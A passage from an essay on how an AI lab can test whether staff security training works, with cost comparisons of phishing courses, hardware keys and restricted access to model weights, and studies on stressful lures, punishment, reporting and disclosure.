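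Limiting who can reach the weights also helps against callers and, unlike keys, against thieves on the staff. Suppose a caller tries 20 employees, each with a 5 percent chance of granting his request. Training that halves each employee's chance of granting it cuts his chance of success from 64 to 40 percent. If the lab instead requires approval from a second person who independently has the same 5 percent chance of granting the request, he succeeds about 5 percent of the time. But if the second approver trusts the first and approves half the requests the first one grants, the caller's chance rises back to 40 percent, the same as with training alone. The people who approve access are therefore among the best candidates for practice.

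### What each option costs

The table compares three options for an invented lab with 3,000 staff, whose time costs $150 an hour.

| Option | Assumptions | Set-up | Each year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly course | One hour per employee, a $20 licence each, 200 hours to run it | None | $540,000 | $1,620,000 |
| Hardware keys | Two $50 keys per employee, half an hour each to enrol, 1,000 hours of engineering; then 400 lost keys a year, each costing $50 and an hour of work | $675,000 | $80,000 | $915,000 |
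| Fewer people with standing access to weights | 2,000 hours of engineering; 150 people lose standing access and each ask for temporary access twice a month, at half an hour of work per request | $300,000 | $270,000 | $1,110,000 |

The licence fee is only a ninth of the course's yearly cost, and nearly all the rest is staff time.

Suppose staff receive 500 skilled phishing messages a year and hand over login details in response to 4 percent of them, resulting in 20 credential thefts. If the course cuts these by 9.5 percent, as the hospital's training after clicks did, it prevents 1.9 a year at about $284,000 each. This estimate is generous to the course, since the hospital's yearly course had no measurable effect. If keys stop 95 percent of the thefts, they prevent 57 in three years at about $16,000 each. The assumptions could be badly wrong and keys would still be the better buy, as long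 as they stopped more than about 5 percent of the thefts.

Once the keys are in place, about one theft a year remains, and the same course would prevent about one every ten years. The course's value then has to come from behaviour that keys don't affect, such as reporting suspicious messages and ringing callers back, so the lab should judge it on that behaviour.

Tests also cost money. Brunken, Buckmann and colleagues (2023), in *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources*, followed a European company with more than 30,000 employees as it chose a phishing simulation. The purchase took 1,794.5 hours of staff time, worth €54,245 at the company's modest wages, not counting the price of the product. At $150 an hour, the same work would cost about $269,000. Choosing a supplier took 14 months, and the people involved mainly hoped the simulation would give them performance figures. A lab that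 only wants to judge one course may do better with a few hundred staged calls than with a subscription.

### How targets spoil a measure

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. The failure rate on phishing tests is more reliable when nobody's bonus depends on it, because a security manager can lower the rate by sending easier test messages. To prevent this, internal audit can draw each message at random from a pool that other people have already rated for difficulty, and keep the choice from the security manager until the message goes out.

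Staff who are judged on how much they report can report everything. If 3,000 employees each forward two harmless emails a week and each email takes five minutes to check, the security team needs 500 hours a week, or about 12 full-time people. The company that Brunken and colleagues studied had abandoned an earlier simulation because reports and questions overwhelmed its service desk. As with staged calls, an evaluator can mix in some genuine but unusual messages and score the difference between the report rates for simulated attacks and genuine messages.

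Teams sometimes know a test is coming. Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (*Simulated Stress*, 2024) interviewed 21 employees of a manufacturing company after a phishing exercise, and four had heard about it beforehand, unofficially, from coworkers. A manager who learns the date and passes it on ruins the test, unlike an employee who spots a fake and warns her neighbours. To catch such leaks, the organiser can add decoy dates to the schedule, on which no message goes out. If staff suddenly start reporting ordinary emails on those days, somebody has leaked the schedule.

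Managers who want a low incident count may also leave incidents unrecorded. An evaluator can estimate how many are missing by comparing two sources. For example, if system logs reveal 40 incidents and staff report 30, with 12 in both, the company has 58 on record. Staff reported 12 of the 40 logged incidents, or 30 percent. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 100, and about 42 are missing from the record. If the recorded total later falls and this estimate does not, the drop reflects less recording rather than fewer incidents. The estimate will be too low if the same conspicuous incidents tend to appear in both sources.

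### Stress and cruel lures

At the manufacturing company, 26.8 percent of more than 16,000 employees clicked on the simulated message and 18.0 percent reported it. Schöps and colleagues asked both groups immediately afterwards to rate their stress from 1 to 10. The 309 respondents who had clicked averaged 5.40, and the 99 who had reported the message averaged 3.39. Those who clicked were also less confident that they could recognise phishing, and one wrote of feeling "worthless within the company". Still, 84 percent of those who gave a written opinion thought the exercise was effective.

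The gap probably overstates the harm. People who clicked rated the stress of their average working day at 5.50, so they were about as stressed as usual after clicking, while those who had just received a congratulatory message were calmer than usual. Only 5.4 percent of those who clicked or reported the message completed the questionnaire. Stress may also contribute to clicking, because PNNL, a US national laboratory, found that people with more work-related distress were more likely to follow a simulated phishing link (PNNL, 2023).

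Some lures do harm. In August 2024 the University of California, Santa Cruz sent its employees a test message about a case of Ebola on campus. Alicia Riley, a sociologist who studies infectious disease, doubted it, checked with colleagues and told the IT department. She was furious to get a reply that began "Good news", Lookout Santa Cruz reports. The security chief apologised for causing panic and possibly undermining trust in public health messages. Riley would be recorded as a success, so the exercise's statistics would not show this harm. The university explained that the test had copied a real incident (Hughey (2024), in *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity*), but a realistic lure can still make staff doubt the next genuine emergency alert.

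In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy offered staff a fake $650 holiday bonus in a phishing test, after telling them there would be no bonus that year, according to The Hill's *GoDaddy uses fake holiday bonus notification to test employees on email phishing* (2020). About 500 people clicked, and the company apologised (NDTV). Attackers use such stories, so banning them from tests makes the tests somewhat easier than real attacks. A lab can make up most of the difference with lures that closely fit people's work, such as a request to review a draft paper. Someone outside the security team should be able to veto a lure about health, pay or layoffs.

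### Whether failures should have consequences

Organisations commonly punish staff for security lapses. In a CREST survey of security awareness professionals, 63 percent of organisations had told an employee's manager about lapses, 42 percent had issued disciplinary warnings, 32 percent had reduced privileged access and 15 percent had named and shamed people.

There is a case for attaching consequences to unsafe behavior. Warnings worked about as well as training in the Swiss phishing trial, and an email telling hospital staff that someone had noticed their snooping nearly ended it. Hydari and colleagues found that people who engaged with the training page after clicking were more likely to click again than people who dismissed it. They think a test without consequences may embolden people, but their finding is weak evidence because people chose whether to engage. A simpler argument is that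 an engineer who can copy model weights and keeps giving away her login is dangerous, whatever her reasons.

The case against punishment rests partly on its side effects. In a laboratory experiment, CREST found that a brief training message, a compulsory course and a loss of pay all made people less susceptible to phishing, but the course and the lost pay also raised anxiety and mental workload and struck people as unfair. CREST also argues that people who fear punishment report attacks late or never, and a late report can harm a lab more than the original click. Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues, in *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, asked 793 people in Britain to rate an imagined phishing exercise from 1 to 10. Dismissal for clicking lowered the rating by 3.4 points and an interview about it by 1.6, while training made no significant difference. Asking staff for consent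 beforehand raised it by 0.9. Eleven participants said they might click on a message they knew was a test as a protest.

Punishing employees for repeat failures also punishes some who were just unlucky. If all 3,000 employees had the same 10 percent chance of failing each of eight messages, about 114 of them would fail at least three times. Some employees are more prone to click than others, but a rule based on three failures doesn't separate them from the unlucky ones.

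A lab can respond to failed drills by restricting access instead of punishing people. Everyone who can approve requests for the model weights has to pass a drill, and anyone who fails loses that power until they have practised and passed. The failure stays out of their personnel file, and staff are never disciplined for slips they report themselves. Deliberate breaches still go through the ordinary disciplinary process. To check whether the rule makes people hide mistakes, the lab can tell a random half of staff about it a few months before the other half and compare how many slips each half reports in the meantime.

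### A one-page report

A board needs enough information to decide whether to keep paying for a course, and an auditor or regulator needs enough to check that decision. One page can be enough for all three. In this invented example, the lab chose at random who would take the course first and tested each person once for each row. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, in percentage points.

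| Behaviour and measure | Untrained | Trained | Effect and range | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted a staged caller's request within a working day (main outcome) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 4 fewer (9 fewer to 1 more) | Calls at night |
| Rang back before acting | 70 of 200 (35%) | 104 of 200 (52%) | 17 more (7 to 27 more) | Cloned voices |
| Reported a simulated phishing message within a day | 135 of 1,500 (9%) | 180 of 1,500 (12%) | 3 more (1 to 5 more) | Personalised messages |
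| Wrongly refused a genuine request | 4 of 100 (4%) | 9 of 100 (9%) | 5 more (2 fewer to 12 more) | Time that staff lost |
| Reported a staged warning sign | 12 of 60 (20%) | 13 of 60 (22%) | 2 more (13 fewer to 16 more) | Senior staff as the suspect |

Below the table, the page lists the date of the analysis plan, who ran the tests, the cost, the completion rate among those assigned to the course, and the people with access who weren't tested, such as vendor workers. The decision comes next. Here the course clearly led more people to call back, but the lab can't yet tell whether it led fewer to let the caller in. Finding out would take about 720 calls in each group, so the lab keeps the call-back practice and tests again. It drops or rewrites the module on warning signs, because the test showed no sign of a useful effect, though with only 60 staged scenes per group it could have missed one.

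The auditor should also get the plan and the raw counts, and should re-score a random sample of the calls. A regulator could ask for the same material, since a lab bound by the EU Code must already describe its security measures in its Model Report. All three should see every outcome in the plan, including those that did not improve.

### What a lab can publish

Labs can publish their test designs, group sizes and decisions without much risk. They should withhold results for individual teams, the lures that worked best, the hours when reports came in slowly and the known gaps in logging, because these would help an attacker choose whom to approach and when.

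Whether to publish the company-wide failure rate is a closer call. A lab that tries to hide the rate by publishing only the effect of training may still reveal it. If the lab reports 200 calls in each group and a fall of 4 points, with a range from a 9.3-point fall to a 1.3-point rise, readers can calculate that the untrained group failed about 10 percent of the time. To keep the rate secret, a lab has to publish only whether the effect met the threshold it set beforehand, or pool its data with other labs. But the rate is probably of little use to attackers. They can already expect about one failure in ten from published trials, which is enough for someone who writes to 50 people. Embarrassment is a more likely reason for secrecy, and a lab could publish its average a year late at little risk.

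### Completion records and duties to show results

Completion records are still useful when a lab has behavioural results. They are easy to collect, nobody can improve them by choosing an easier test message, and they help in interpreting a disappointing trial. Suppose the failure rate is 2 percentage points lower among staff assigned to a course than in the control group, but only half of those assigned took it. If being assigned the course had no effect on those who skipped it, the course cut failures by about 4 points among those who took it. Low attendance is then as much of a problem for the lab as the course's content.

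Current rules mostly require only these records. A duty to show results would give security managers a reason, and a budget, to find out whether their courses work. One objection is that if a regulator set a maximum failure rate of 5 percent, many labs would meet it by using very easy tests. This is a good argument against a target, but a weaker one against a duty to run a comparison and disclose the result, especially if an outside tester chooses the messages. Labs would still want to look better than their rivals, so some incentive to game the tests would remain.

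The burden on small firms is a more serious objection. A company with 60 staff would have 30 in each group and could reliably detect only a very large improvement, such as a fall in failures from 50 percent to about 18. It would be paying for a trial that could hardly ever give an answer. But a small company that holds the weights of a very capable model is as attractive to a thief as a large one, so exempting it by headcount would be a mistake. A regulator could instead ask the largest developers for the full comparison and let small ones report how each of their few staff with access handled a staged request, without claiming anything about the effect of training.
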